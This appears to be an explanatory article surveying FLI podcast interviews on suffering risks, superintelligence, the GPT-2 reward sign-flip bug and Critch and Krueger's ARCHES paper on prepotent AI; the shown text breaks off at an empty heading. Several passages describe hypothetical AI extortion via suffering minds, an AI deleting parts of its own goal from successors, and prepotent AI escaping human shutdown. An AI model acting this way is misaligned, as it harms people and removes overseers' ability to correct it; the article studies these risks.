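# Lucas Perry's interviews on suffering risks, cooperative AI and the long-term future, and the Tobias Baumann episodes that followed them

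## The podcast, its hosts and the ideas the interviews assume

The AI Alignment Podcast was an interview series from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies such as AI and nuclear weapons. It ran from 2018 to 2020, and FLI counts 29 episodes. The series covered the alignment problem, which is how to build AI systems that do what people intend and value. Its host was Lucas Perry, who worked on AI and nuclear risk projects at FLI. Several of his interviews there, and later on FLI's general podcast, were about the far future. They discussed outcomes worse than extinction, a world of many competing AI systems, and early choices that later generations might be unable to undo.

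### The series and its hosts

FLI was publishing podcast interviews before Perry's series began. Ariel Conn's *Nuclear Risk In The 21st Century* (2016) discussed nuclear deterrence and the consequences of nuclear war. Perry's alignment series opened in April 2018 with *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), in which a Berkeley doctoral student explained how a machine might work out a person's goals by watching their behaviour. The episode is dated 4 April on FLI's main website and 25 April on its podcast site. Perry told listeners that the series would cover social, political, ethical and technical questions, and that the meaning of "value-aligned" was itself an open question. His guests came from machine learning, governance, psychology and philosophy, and he interviewed them at length. In the Andrew Critch episode, the final remarks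 begin an hour and 49 minutes in.

The Critch conversation of September 2020 is the latest on the podcast site's dated list for the series. Perry continued interviewing for the general FLI podcast, in episodes such as *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021). His last episode as host was *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), released on 4 March. He said there that he was moving on, that FLI was hiring a new host, and that he would start his own podcast about wisdom, philosophy, science and technology. Play Podcasts' *Future of Life Institute Podcast*, a third-party listing, has no episodes for the next seven months. Gus Docker introduced himself as the new host on 6 October, at the start of *Philip Reiner on Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2022). The institute's *About* page for the podcast still lists him as host and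 director.

Docker, not Perry, interviewed Tobias Baumann in two episodes about suffering risks that the institute released a week apart in March 2023, *Tobias Baumann on Artificial Sentience and Reducing the Risk of Astronomical Suffering* (2023) and *Tobias Baumann on Space Colonization and Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The institute doesn't name a host in its written summaries of the episodes, but the Center for Reducing Suffering, which Baumann co-founded, names Docker as the host of both in *Tobias Baumann Discusses S-Risks & Avoiding the Worst on FLI Podcast*.

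Seven interviews, five by Perry and two by Docker, deal with these long-term questions:

| Date | Guest | Host | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2018 | Kaj Sotala | Lucas Perry | How superintelligence could cause or prevent vast suffering |
| 16 August 2018 | Brian Tomasik and David Pearce | Lucas Perry | What suffering and joy are, and whether moral facts exist |
| 18 February 2020 | Nicolas Moës and Jared Brown | Lucas Perry | Why present AI policy matters in the long term |
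| 16 September 2020 | Andrew Critch | Lucas Perry | Existential risk from many AI systems and competing interests |
| 21 April 2021 | Jaan Tallinn | Lucas Perry | Coordination, and the adoption of AI as a form of delegation |
| 2 March 2023 | Tobias Baumann | Gus Docker | Suffering risks and artificial sentience |
| 9 March 2023 | Tobias Baumann | Gus Docker | Space colonization and cooperative AI |

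### Perry as an interviewer

Perry came to the series through the question of how anyone could align AI with human values when humans disagree about what they value. He discussed it in February 2018 as a guest on the institute's *AI and the Value Alignment Problem with Meia Chita-Tegmark and Lucas Perry* (2018). The question leads fairly quickly from engineering to ethics, and Perry went on to spend three consecutive episodes, from August to October 2018, on moral philosophy.

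In the institute's *The Metaethics of Joy, Suffering, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Tomasik and Pearce discussed what kind of thing suffering is and whether there are moral facts. Moral realists hold that there are, and anti-realists deny it. In the institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), the philosopher then discussed how to proceed when one does not know which moral theory is right. The institute's *On Becoming a Moral Realist with Peter Singer* (2018) was about Singer's shift to moral realism. He had also stopped judging acts by whether they satisfy preferences and begun judging them by the pleasure and suffering they cause.

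Whether moral realism is true affects what one should want from an aligned system. If suffering is bad whatever anyone thinks of it, an AI could follow human preferences perfectly and still do great wrong, for instance to animals whose suffering most people tolerate. An anti-realist can condemn the same outcome, but only according to a particular set of values, and then has to explain why the AI should adopt them.

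The mind was another frequent subject of Perry's interviews. The institute's episode list includes a 2019 conversation on consciousness and qualia (the felt qualities of experience) and one from January 2020 on personal identity. Perry took this interest further after the alignment series ended. On 15 October 2020 the podcast's guest was Stephen Batchelor, a former monk who teaches a secular form of Buddhism. According to the episode note on Metacast's *Future of Life Institute Podcast*, their topics included aspects of human nature that contribute to existential risk and the wisdom people need to manage technology.

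On 9 February 2021, Perry released a conversation with John Prendergast, a former adjunct professor of psychology, on non-dual awareness, roughly a state in which the sense of being a separate self falls away. The episode note, which survives in the listing *Explore every episode of the podcast Future of Life Institute Podcast*, calls it a "special release" rather than a regular FLI podcast, on a direction that Perry "feels has an important relationship with AI alignment and existential risk issues". Near the end, they discussed how such "waking up" might apply to the creation of artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Perry's view fits his other interviews, which often treat the state of human minds and values as part of the AI problem, but neither episode note mentions any evidence that contemplative practice makes AI developers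 safer.

Perry often built up a long argument of his own and then asked the guest whether it was right, so a reader who skims a transcript could easily credit his argument to the guest. In the institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), he spent two paragraphs arguing that technologies tend to create suffering as a by-product of getting people what they want, using slavery and factory farming as examples. Sotala, a researcher who had written a paper on the subject with Lukas Gloor, replied that this "sounds like a reasonable characterization".

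### Bostrom's grid and two kinds of risk

The Sotala episode opens with a grid that the philosopher Nick Bostrom devised for sorting risks by scope and severity. Scope is how many people a bad outcome affects and whether it reaches later generations. Severity is how badly it affects each person. As an example of a risk low in both, Perry mentioned losing a hair next week, which is almost certain to happen. A fatal car crash is terminal in severity but narrow in scope. Existential risks are both terminal and transgenerational, since they would kill the people now alive and prevent later generations from existing.

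In his introduction, Perry then extends the grid to outcomes that are still transgenerational in scope but worse than terminal in severity, which he describes as "hellish". Suffering risks, or s-risks, are risks of such outcomes. Sotala defined an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. For existential risk, he recalled Bostrom's definition, which covers the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic curtailment of its potential.

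The grid is a good introduction to these ideas, but it does not match the definitions exactly. "Terminal" is too narrow, because a permanent world tyranny could count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's wording even if it killed nobody. "Hellish" is also inexact, because Sotala's definition sets a threshold for total suffering, regardless of how much happiness exists alongside it. A civilization spread across many galaxies could be happy on the whole and still contain more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. Sotala accepted that such a future would not be worse than extinction under some value systems, though he thought it would probably be well worth avoiding under all of them.

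Perry asked whether s-risks are a subset of existential risks. Sotala answered that it depends on what "potential" means. If humanity's potential is a civilization of happy people in which nobody needs to suffer, then vast suffering curtails it, and s-risks are existential risks. But someone might think of potential as survival, expansion and technical achievement, in which case a civilization could fulfill its potential and still be full of suffering.

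A practical disagreement lies behind the question of terms. Sotala was motivated partly by the thought that horrors on the scale of the Holocaust might happen repeatedly as humanity spreads through space. Work that only prevents extinction makes a large future more likely but no kinder. This won't much bother people who expect the future to go well, but those who fear it could go very badly have a reason to work on its quality as well as on preventing extinction. S-risk research grew out of that concern.

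### Superintelligence, singletons and suffering-focused ethics

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. In the Sotala interview, Perry listed the features that make such a system unlike a very clever person. It would run at the speed of computers instead of brains, it could copy itself easily, and it could quickly write and install new software where humans need years of learning. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and co-founder of FLI, told Perry in the institute's 2021 episode that humans run about a million to a billion times slower than an AI would. At the low end, the AI would get through a year's worth of human thinking in about 32 seconds.

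Sotala agreed with Perry's list and added that he thought it all led to the possibility of a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single agent or body that controls the world at the highest level. A world government could be one in principle, but Sotala could not foresee many routes to a singleton other than superintelligence. The idea matters for s-risks because a singleton would have no rival to stop it if it did not care about suffering. One that did care could prevent suffering that is beyond the reach of any government or company today.

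Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give reducing suffering priority over other goods. Sotala's employer at the time, the Foundational Research Institute, based its work on these views. It was the research arm of the Effective Altruism Foundation, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Suffering-focused views differ in how strong the priority is, and this can change whether a world is judged better than an empty one. If a world has 900 happy lives, each counted as plus one, and 100 miserable lives, each counted as minus one, it scores 800. If each miserable life counts ten times as much, the same world scores 900 minus 1,000, or minus 100, which is worse than an empty world's score of zero.

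A person does not have to hold a suffering-focused view to worry about s-risks, because someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally will still want to avoid an enormous amount of suffering. Suffering-focused ethics changes how high s-risks rank against extinction and how much future happiness a person would give up to reduce them.

### Expected value

Arguments about the far future lean heavily on expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. Very large numbers have a strange effect on such sums. Imagine two dangers, with invented figures:

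- Danger A has a 50% chance of causing severe suffering for one million people. The expected number of victims is 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000.
- Danger B has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing severe suffering for 10²⁰ beings, a one followed by twenty zeros. The expected number is 10⁻⁹ × 10²⁰ = 10¹¹, or 100 billion.

Danger B will almost certainly never happen, yet it makes up more than 99.999% of the total. Someone who considered only the total would put nearly all their effort into preventing B and ignore a 50% chance of disaster for a million people.

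The result depends on the probability used. If the chance of B is one in a trillion, B still outweighs A by 200 to 1. If it is one in a million billion, the expected number drops to 100,000 and A outweighs B. Forecasters couldn't determine which figure is right from experiments or historical records, because the event has never occurred.

Perry gave Sotala an extreme version of the problem, known to philosophers as Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands a million dollars and says that if you refuse, he will simulate 10⁴⁰ conscious minds that suffer until the universe dies. Perry answered that the likelihood is so low that you would not have to deal with it. Most people would agree, but the arithmetic alone does not justify that answer. Even at a probability of 10⁻³⁰, the expected number of victims is ten billion, more than everyone now alive. The mugger can also make the number in his threat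 as large as he likes. Refusing him on principle requires believing either that the probability shrinks at least as fast as the threat grows, or that some probabilities are too small to act on at all.

Sotala's own test for whether a risk deserves work includes something like the second answer. The outcome must be severe enough, work must be able to reduce its probability or severity, and it must have "some reasonable probability" of happening, though he did not say how high that is. When Perry described s-risks as vast and neglected but low in probability, Sotala replied that some of his colleagues thought risks of extreme suffering might be very plausible, perhaps more probable than extinction, though this depended on a lot of assumptions. If those colleagues are right, the case for working on s-risks is not a Pascal's mugging, because it does not rely on tiny probabilities.

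## 2018: Kaj Sotala on how superintelligence could cause or prevent vast suffering

Sotala came on the Future of Life Institute podcast in June 2018 to discuss *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), a paper he had written with Lukas Gloor, a colleague at the Foundational Research Institute. In it, they argue that work on s-risks is about as important as work on extinction risks. The paper is built around Sotala's three conditions for a risk to merit work, which he took Perry through in order: severity, probability, and whether anyone can do anything about it.

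### Three kinds of outcome

The case for severity is that if a person can meet a fate worse than death, a civilization might meet one worse than extinction. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of hospital patients with severe illnesses, most of whom rated incontinence, reliance on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. Those patients were judging the conditions in advance, but some people who live with terrible illness do choose euthanasia where it is legal.

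To compare such futures, Sotala used the simple plus-one and minus-one scoring, with no extra weight on unhappy lives. Here is an imaginary civilization, with lives in trillions:

| Era | Happy lives | Unhappy lives | Score for the era | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 100 | +600 | +600 |
| 2 | 300 | 500 | −200 | +400 |
| 3 | 200 | 900 | −700 | −300 |

Most people in era 1 are happy, but it is still an astronomical suffering outcome, assuming that its 100 trillion unhappy lives contain more severe suffering than all of Earth's history. Era 2 is a net suffering outcome because its unhappy lives outnumber its happy ones. If history stopped there, the total would still be +400, and an optimist could call era 2 a terrible period in a worthwhile history. Era 3 lowers the total to −300. Unhappy lives now outnumber happy ones across all of history, which makes it a pan-generational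 net suffering outcome and means that, on this scoring, it would have been better if nobody had lived.

The score ignores intensity, so a life of mild gloom counts the same as a life of torture. The two "net" categories also depend only on proportions, so a village of ten people could meet the definition of a net suffering outcome with far too little suffering to count as an s-risk.

Era 1 belongs with the other two because even a small fraction of a very large population can be a huge number of minds. Sotala and Gloor quote an estimate by Bostrom that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of them lived in agony, that would be 10¹⁶ minds, over a million times the number of people alive today.

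### How a superintelligence could cause it

In most of the paper's scenarios, suffering is a by-product of an AI pursuing some other goal, and the system places no weight on avoiding it. Few of the scenarios involve an AI that aims to cause suffering.

**Suffering subroutines** are worker robots or smaller programs that a superintelligence might build to do parts of its work, and that suffer. Pain evolved as a way to steer animals, which suggests that it may be a simple way to control behaviour. If it were also the most efficient way to control these workers, the AI could build enormous numbers of them. Sotala pointed out that humans run factory farms but also campaign against them, whereas an AI with nothing like empathy would have no such internal opposition.

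Even an AI with a recognizable human ethic could do this. Sotala and Gloor imagine one that follows classical utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, and accepts another of Bostrom's estimates, that each second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. Taking an hour to design robots that feel no pain would then lose 3.6 × 10¹⁷ potential lives, so the AI might decide to send the suffering robots now.

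**Mind crime** is Bostrom's term for harm to sentient beings inside a computer simulation. An AI might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, put them in various situations to study human psychology, and delete them afterwards. It might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth to learn how common intelligent life is, and so repeat the suffering of wild animals.

In a **flawed realization**, the developers get human values mostly right, but the remaining error is disastrous. An AI that learns values from the historical record could pick up some that people have since abandoned. In Victorian London, for example, opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth thought the risk of "improper" dreams mattered more than the pain. An AI that gave such values too much weight could preserve suffering on principle. Sotala and Gloor conclude that a near miss could produce much more suffering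 than an AI with goals unrelated to ours.

**Extortion.** If two superintelligences come into conflict and only one of them has the goal of preventing suffering, the other could create suffering minds, or threaten to, until it got what it wanted. Compassion therefore makes an AI a better target. This pathway requires at least two powerful agents, so a singleton would be safe from it unless it met a rival from elsewhere in space. Tobias Baumann has proposed surrogate goals as a defence, which would draw such threats toward something harmless.

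**Unrestricted private computing.** The creators of the first superintelligence might tell it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy to use as they like. Sotala and Gloor say this would "practically guarantee" widespread cruelty. If one person in a million wanted to torture simulated minds, there would be 8,000 such people in a population of eight billion, each with a planet's worth of computing power and no one to stop them.

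### Whether a mind needs to suffer

Most of these pathways assume that software can suffer. Perry asked Sotala whether minds need suffering at all, or whether a mind could run on "gradients of bliss", David Pearce's idea of a creature that learns from the difference between good and even better experiences. Sotala leaned toward thinking that pain and suffering are separable. He mentioned pain asymbolia, a condition in which people with certain brain injuries report feeling pain but do not mind it. This is good evidence that the sensation can occur without the distress, but weaker evidence that a mind without distress could look after itself equally well.

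Two months later, Perry interviewed Pearce and Brian Tomasik together for the Future of Life Institute. Pearce co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering. Tomasik helped found the institute where Sotala worked. Both give suffering special moral priority, but they disagree about which things can suffer.

Pearce thought software could take over the useful functions of pain. Engineers can already build robots that avoid damage without what he called the "nasty raw feels". For living creatures, he proposed raising the whole range of experience, so that it runs from perhaps +70 to +100 instead of today's roughly −10 to +10. They would still find some things better than others, but their worst moments would be wonderful by present standards.

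Pearce also thought that today's kind of digital computer would never be conscious, because it cannot bind many separate pieces of processing into one experience. He asked Perry to imagine every American exchanging signals at great speed as part of a huge computation. Pearce thought the population would not become a single conscious mind, and he saw no reason why a digital computer would either.

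Tomasik replied that digital computation can be similar enough to what a brain does. In the earlier interview, Sotala had reported Tomasik's view that any negative feedback might amount to some level of suffering. On that view, a system that learns from its mistakes could not entirely avoid suffering, though Tomasik gives very simple minds little moral weight.

The two positions lead to different advice for AI developers. On Pearce's view, suffering subroutines and mind crime cannot happen on ordinary computers, so only living things and perhaps some future kind of machine could suffer. An unconscious AI could still fill space with miserable organisms, though Pearce thought it would not understand what it was doing. On Tomasik's view, ordinary training that penalizes errors may already do a small amount of moral harm, so developers should care how many such systems they run and how complex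 they are.

Pearce admitted that the subject has "a shortage of any real empirical tests", and Sotala said he had no rigorous argument for his optimism. But wrongly following Pearce would be a worse mistake for a developer than wrongly following Tomasik, because it could create suffering on the scale that Sotala and Gloor describe, whereas the other mistake would only waste some effort.

### Alignment work and fail-safes

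The paper's first recommendation is ordinary alignment research. Almost nobody wants a future full of suffering, so an AI that shares human values should avoid creating one and stop others from doing so. Sotala and Gloor also favour measures against arms races, because rushing makes alignment harder.

Their more distinctive proposal is the fail-safe, a mechanism meant to make the outcome as good as possible if control of the AI fails. One version would give the AI the goal of buying time for people to work on alignment. Another would give it a fallback goal, simpler and less ambitious than its main goal, which would take over if certain safety criteria were no longer met.

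Sotala and Gloor think it is much easier to specify a future that isn't terrible than an ideal one, because human values are complicated and an ideal future requires getting many details right. That seems plausible, but the easier target still needs a definition of suffering. An engineer who adopted Pearce's definition would leave out all the digital minds that Tomasik wants to protect. People with different values would also have to agree on the safety criteria that trigger the fallback, and it would have to start at the right moment. Sotala and Gloor also warn that if the fallback goal were to reduce suffering, a rival superintelligence could exploit it for extortion.

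### The flipped sign

Sotala also described a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Suppose an AI ranks futures by V, a complete measure of human values. It might score a wonderful future at +100, extinction at 0 and universal torture at −100, and would choose the wonderful future. If an error replaces V with −V, the scores become −100, 0 and +100, and the AI chooses universal torture. It can find the worst possible future because the measure its designers gave it identifies that future.

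*Hyperexistential separation*, the page that sets out the proposal, rejects an easy patch. Designers could tell the AI that the worst possible thing is something meaningless, such as a piece of paper with a particular code written on it. If the AI's goal were then flipped, it would fill the universe with paper. But a properly working AI could see that the only reason anyone would make such papers is that its own goal mentions them. It would then have a reason to delete that part of the goal from any successor it built.

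Yudkowsky's preferred solution is never to give an early AI a full account of human values, and especially not the part that distinguishes death from things worse than death. All of those outcomes would get the same label, so in the example, extinction and torture would both score 0 before and after a flip. The AI might destroy everyone, but it would have no reason to seek out torture.

This safeguard rules out trying to teach an early AI everything that humans value, which some alignment researchers have wanted to do. It is also difficult to apply to today's language models, because developers train them on huge amounts of human writing, which describes at length what people dread.

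A small accident of this kind has happened. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes training a language model to continue passages in a chosen style. People picked the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The researchers then trained the language model to earn a high reward, with a "KL penalty" for drifting too far from its original way of writing.

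*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the paper on the same experiments, gives the form of the ideal result:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

ρ is the original model's probability of writing continuation y after text x, r is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If two continuations are equally likely under the original model, their rewards are +2 and −2, and β is 1, then the ideal model is exp(4), or about 55, times as likely to write the better one. If −r replaces r, it is about 55 times as likely to write the worse one. Gibberish stays unlikely in both cases because ρ is low for it.

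OpenAI saw something much like this. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward, which alone would usually have produced incoherent text. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model's text stayed fluent while training pushed it toward the lowest ratings. OpenAI had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

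The bug illustrates well the mechanism Yudkowsky was worried about. The raters had marked one kind of text as especially bad, which unintentionally gave the flipped model a target. If they had rated all bad text equally low, nothing would have steered the model toward that kind. In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum writer who had thought of worse-than-death scenarios as a form of Pascal's mugging raised the question again after reading about the bug.

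The incident is limited evidence about superintelligence, because the model could only write text and its developers could discard it. OpenAI suggested letting any rater halt a bad training run, which works as long as people can still switch the system off. The incident makes a sign error more plausible, but it doesn't show how often one would get through the testing of a far more powerful system.

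### How likely s-risks are

Near the start of the interview, Perry called s-risks "low in probability". By the end he called them "of comparable probability" to existential risks, and Sotala replied, "Yeah, exactly." Neither of them gave a number in between, and Sotala said it was impossible to estimate the probability because so much depends on one's assumptions. When Perry asked for a more formal comparison, Sotala knew of none for either kind of risk, apart from work on particular causes of extinction such as nuclear war. The paper's abstract also calls the two kinds of risk comparable in probability, but both statements are judgments.

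Sotala and Gloor give reasons why the probability isn't tiny. Technology has often made new kinds of suffering possible, and competition can push people into outcomes that nobody wants. They also report counterarguments. Ben West argued that people who cause suffering are generally "not evil, just lazy", and will stop when a kinder method becomes cheaper, as meat grown from cells might. Carl Shulman argued that even a slight bias toward benevolence could lead advanced civilizations to create more intense pleasure than intense suffering. His argument suggests that suffering is less likely to outweigh pleasure, but it does little to rule out a huge amount of suffering.

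*Hyperexistential separation* is more skeptical about the worst cases. It argues that most simple goals would kill everyone if a superintelligence pursued them, but that a fate worse than death is "a much smaller target" because the AI would have to single out that kind of outcome. The argument works well for deliberate torture but less well for suffering subroutines, where suffering only has to be useful to the AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk's later *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* helps to separate these cases by dividing s-risks into incidental ones, which are side effects of large-scale goals, agential ones, which powerful beings cause on purpose, and natural ones, which occur without intervention. "Comparable to extinction" is easier to defend for incidental s-risks than for agential ones.

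Bostrom's "maxipok" rule recommends maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Sotala and Gloor did not reject the rule, but they complained that in practice people read it as being about extinction and forget futures with negative value. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research group Forethought, goes further and argues against maxipok itself, on the grounds that many actions can improve the long-term future without reducing existential risk. This argument supports working to make the future better, but it does not show that s-risks are likely.

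### Suffering against extinction

Even if people agreed on the probabilities, they would still disagree about how to rank these futures. Classical utilitarians treat happiness and suffering symmetrically. They could accept eras 1 and 2 in the table above, though with regret, because the total is still +400. They would judge the history with era 3 to be worse than extinction.

Prioritarians believe that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. In Sotala's example, five points of extra happiness do more good for someone in hellish conditions than for someone already doing well. Whether prioritarians would prefer extinction depends on how much extra weight they give to the worse off. If each unhappy life counted three times, eras 1 and 2 together would score 1,000 minus 1,800, or −800. A prioritarian would then reject a history that a classical utilitarian accepts.

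Suffering-focused thinkers go further. Some hold that it is good to make people happy but not especially good to create happy people, so they don't see the happy lives that extinction prevents as a great loss. Others believe that no amount of happiness can make up for torture, so they consider era 1 already worse than an empty universe if its unhappy lives include torture.

In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord argues against this last idea and other forms of negative utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that leads to the least suffering. He asks readers to imagine a scale of pains from agony down to a pinprick, with barely noticeable steps between them. If each pain is only finitely worse than the next one down, agony is only finitely worse than a pinprick, and enough happiness can outweigh agony. Anyone who denies this has to say that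 at some point a barely noticeable increase makes the pain infinitely worse. Ord admits that a determined opponent could accept that.

He considers another argument stronger. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness. Under a theory that weighs suffering more than twice as heavily as happiness, the trade is wrong, even though it would make every person better off. This is a real difficulty for negative utilitarianism as a complete theory, but less of a problem for people worried about s-risks, because in s-risk scenarios the suffering and the happiness usually fall to different people.

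In his essay, Ord also repeats the best-known objection, that a strict negative utilitarian would support destroying the world to end its suffering. Tomasik told Perry that negative utilitarians should not try this, since they would almost certainly fail and turn people against their cause. His reasons are practical, so the theory still has this implication.

A better reply is that classical utilitarianism has equally alarming implications, so world destruction is a poor reason for preferring either theory to the other. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* argues that classical utilitarianism would approve of creating any amount of extreme suffering if it made enough happy people even happier. It adds that someone can give suffering priority and still hold other values that forbid killing. Pearce made a similar point to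 Perry about classical utilitarianism: a superintelligence that followed it would apparently have to convert everything within reach, including us, into matter optimized for bliss. Johan Gustafsson, who later wrote his own paper against negative utilitarianism, conceded that many of the usual objections have counterparts for the classical view, as the Center for Reducing Suffering notes in its response to him.

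Sotala doubted that anyone would settle these disputes to everyone's satisfaction, because he suspected that they come down to intuitions shaped by genes and upbringing. He gave Perry an example of a choice people could face as a result. If some other danger were about to wipe out humanity, people might be tempted to switch on an untested AI, reasoning that they would die anyway, but someone who feared s-risks could reasonably want to leave it off.

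Sotala suggested that people with different values should cooperate on measures that lower the risk of either extinction or astronomical suffering without raising the other, or that lower both. He counted alignment research among these measures, but his own account of flawed realization makes that less certain. Research that turned an indifferent AI into an almost aligned one would reduce the risk of extinction but might increase the risk of astronomical suffering. Fail-safes fit his rule better because they are meant to limit the damage when alignment only partly succeeds.

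## 2020 and 2021: many AI systems, competition and early policy choices

Most of Sotala's scenarios depend on the goals of a single superintelligence. Perry's September 2020 interview with Andrew Critch was instead about a world in which many AI systems act for many owners, and humanity could die out without any one of them being the cause. They discussed a long paper that Critch, a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, had written with David Krueger of the University of Montreal. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examine how each of 29 areas of AI research might lower the risk of human extinction, and what harm it might do. Much of this overlaps with what researchers now call cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and the people they act for can reach good joint outcomes and avoid costly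 conflict.

### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger do not start from superintelligence, because they think an AI could endanger humanity without outdoing people at nearly everything. They start from *prepotent* AI. An AI system or technology is prepotent if deploying it would

- transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, counting the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and
- leave humans unable to stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed that they wanted to.

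Any one of several abilities might be enough to make an AI prepotent. It might do science and engineering better than all the world's experts combined, copy itself faster than people could respond, or talk nations into handing over their resources. Critch and Krueger compare the self-copying AI to a virus, which can kill a large animal without being more intelligent than it because the virus only has to get past the animal's immune system.

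Critch and Krueger then argue that humans are fragile because we need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, clean water and complicated food, while machines can already work under the ocean and on Mars. Most big changes to the Earth would kill us, so a prepotent AI built with no effort at safety probably would too. CHAI's announcement of the paper, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"* (2020), calls the threat from prepotence "arguably inevitable". The paper itself is more careful, saying that coordinated work on safety would lower the risk but that nobody yet has a theory good enough to tell by how much. That caution seems right, because the fragility argument is strongest for random changes, and developers will not choose changes at random when they need the same air as everyone else.

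In the paper, a prepotent AI counts as misaligned only if humans could not survive it. Critch and Krueger chose survival as the criterion because it is concrete and almost everyone wants it. They explicitly leave out flawed realizations and other bad futures in which humanity survives. By their standard, an AI that kept humanity alive and filled the galaxy with suffering minds would not be misaligned. The paper is therefore relevant to s-risks mainly for its discussion of competition.

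### Delegating to one AI or to many

Critch and Krueger describe the use of AI as delegation: people want something done and hand the task to a machine. They sort cases by how many human parties and how many AI systems take part, with the humans always first. A company or government can count as a single party if it is united enough to be treated as one person. The examples here are invented:

| Case | Example |
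|---|---|
| Single/single | One person has one AI assistant manage a diary |
| Single/multi | One bank runs many trading programs |
| Multi/single | Several countries share one AI that manages a river |
| Multi/multi | Rival banks' trading programs deal with one another |

In each case, people need three abilities for delegation to go well. **Comprehension** is understanding how a system works and what it will do. **Instruction** is conveying to the system what it should do. **Control** is keeping or regaining command of the situation when comprehension and instruction fail, for example by shutting the system down.

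A single owner may be able to control a single machine just by unplugging it. Control is harder for the countries that share the river system. If any one of them can switch it off, each can threaten to do so to get its way. If all of them have to agree, one country can keep a failing system running. Critch and Krueger list shared control as a separate research problem. They also point out that some machines, such as the internet, have no owner who could switch them off.

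Most technical work on catastrophic AI risk up to 2020 was about the single/single case. Critch and Krueger thought that case would not last long once someone had a powerful AI, a claim they called the multiplicity thesis. Outsiders would want a share of control, and the creators might disagree over how to use it. The creators would also have a commercial reason to sell copies, and rival laboratories would try to build their own. Sotala's singleton would be an exception, but only if it took control before any of this happened.

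### Harm that no owner has to pay for

Critch's central claim in the interview was about externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction, such as a factory's smoke reaching its neighbours. According to the Future of Life Institute's notes for the episode, he thought the most likely source of existential risk was externalities from competition among many AIs and their owners, in areas where commercial incentives do not reward safety.

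Companies have good reason to make an AI do what its user wants, because users will not pay for one that doesn't. They have much less reason to find out how it will behave among thousands of AIs from other companies, or to prevent damage that is spread thinly over everybody. Critch also thought that research on the single/single case makes AI more useful and so speeds up its spread, which means that concentrating on that case alone could increase the risk.

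A small game shows how faithful AIs can leave their owners worse off. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Two companies, A and B, each have an AI that runs their operations. Human checks slow the AI down, and each company can keep them or drop them. Each cell gives A's profit and then B's, in millions of dollars a year:

| | B keeps checks | B drops checks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps checks** | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
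| **A drops checks** | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

Suppose A asks its AI for honest advice. If B keeps its checks, A earns 10 million by dropping its own and 8 million by keeping them. If B drops its checks, A earns 5 million by dropping its own and 3 million by keeping them. A earns 2 million more by dropping them in either case, so a faithful AI recommends that, and B's AI gives B the same advice. Both companies end up with 5 million when they could have had 8 million. Neither AI has disobeyed or misled anyone, and making them more loyal would not change the payoffs.

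Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and there are ways out of it. A fine of 3 million for dropping checks would make keeping them the better choice whatever the other company did. Repetition can also help. Suppose each company keeps its checks until the other drops them, and then drops its own for good. If *p* is the chance that there will be another year, keeping the checks is at least as profitable as cheating when

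8/(1 − *p*) ≥ 10 + 5*p*/(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* has to be at least 0.4. Real companies usually expect to be in business next year, so this is encouraging. But it works only if each can see what the other is doing, and if no single year's cheating can win the whole market or do irreparable damage.

The table also leaves out harm to the public. Suppose each company that drops its checks does $20 million of damage to the public, and the bottom right cell is changed to 9 and 9. The two companies would now agree to drop their checks, and the public would lose $40 million. Better bargaining between owners solves the first problem but may worsen this second one, which fits the word "externality" better.

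Critch and Krueger give larger examples. In one, a company deploys an AI that falls just short of prepotence because it lacks some ability. Another group then publishes an algorithm, and the AI finds it and uses it to gain that ability. Neither group had built a prepotent AI, so neither had tested one for safety.

Another example is an economy of automated corporations that mine, manufacture and trade with one another. If they no longer needed human workers or customers, people would have nothing left to bargain with, and the corporations' waste and use of resources could eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. A lot would have to go wrong for this to happen. The corporations would have to operate without people at every stage, from mining to power generation, and governments would have to fail to stop them by law or force while it was still possible.

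### Whether aligned AIs would help their owners coordinate

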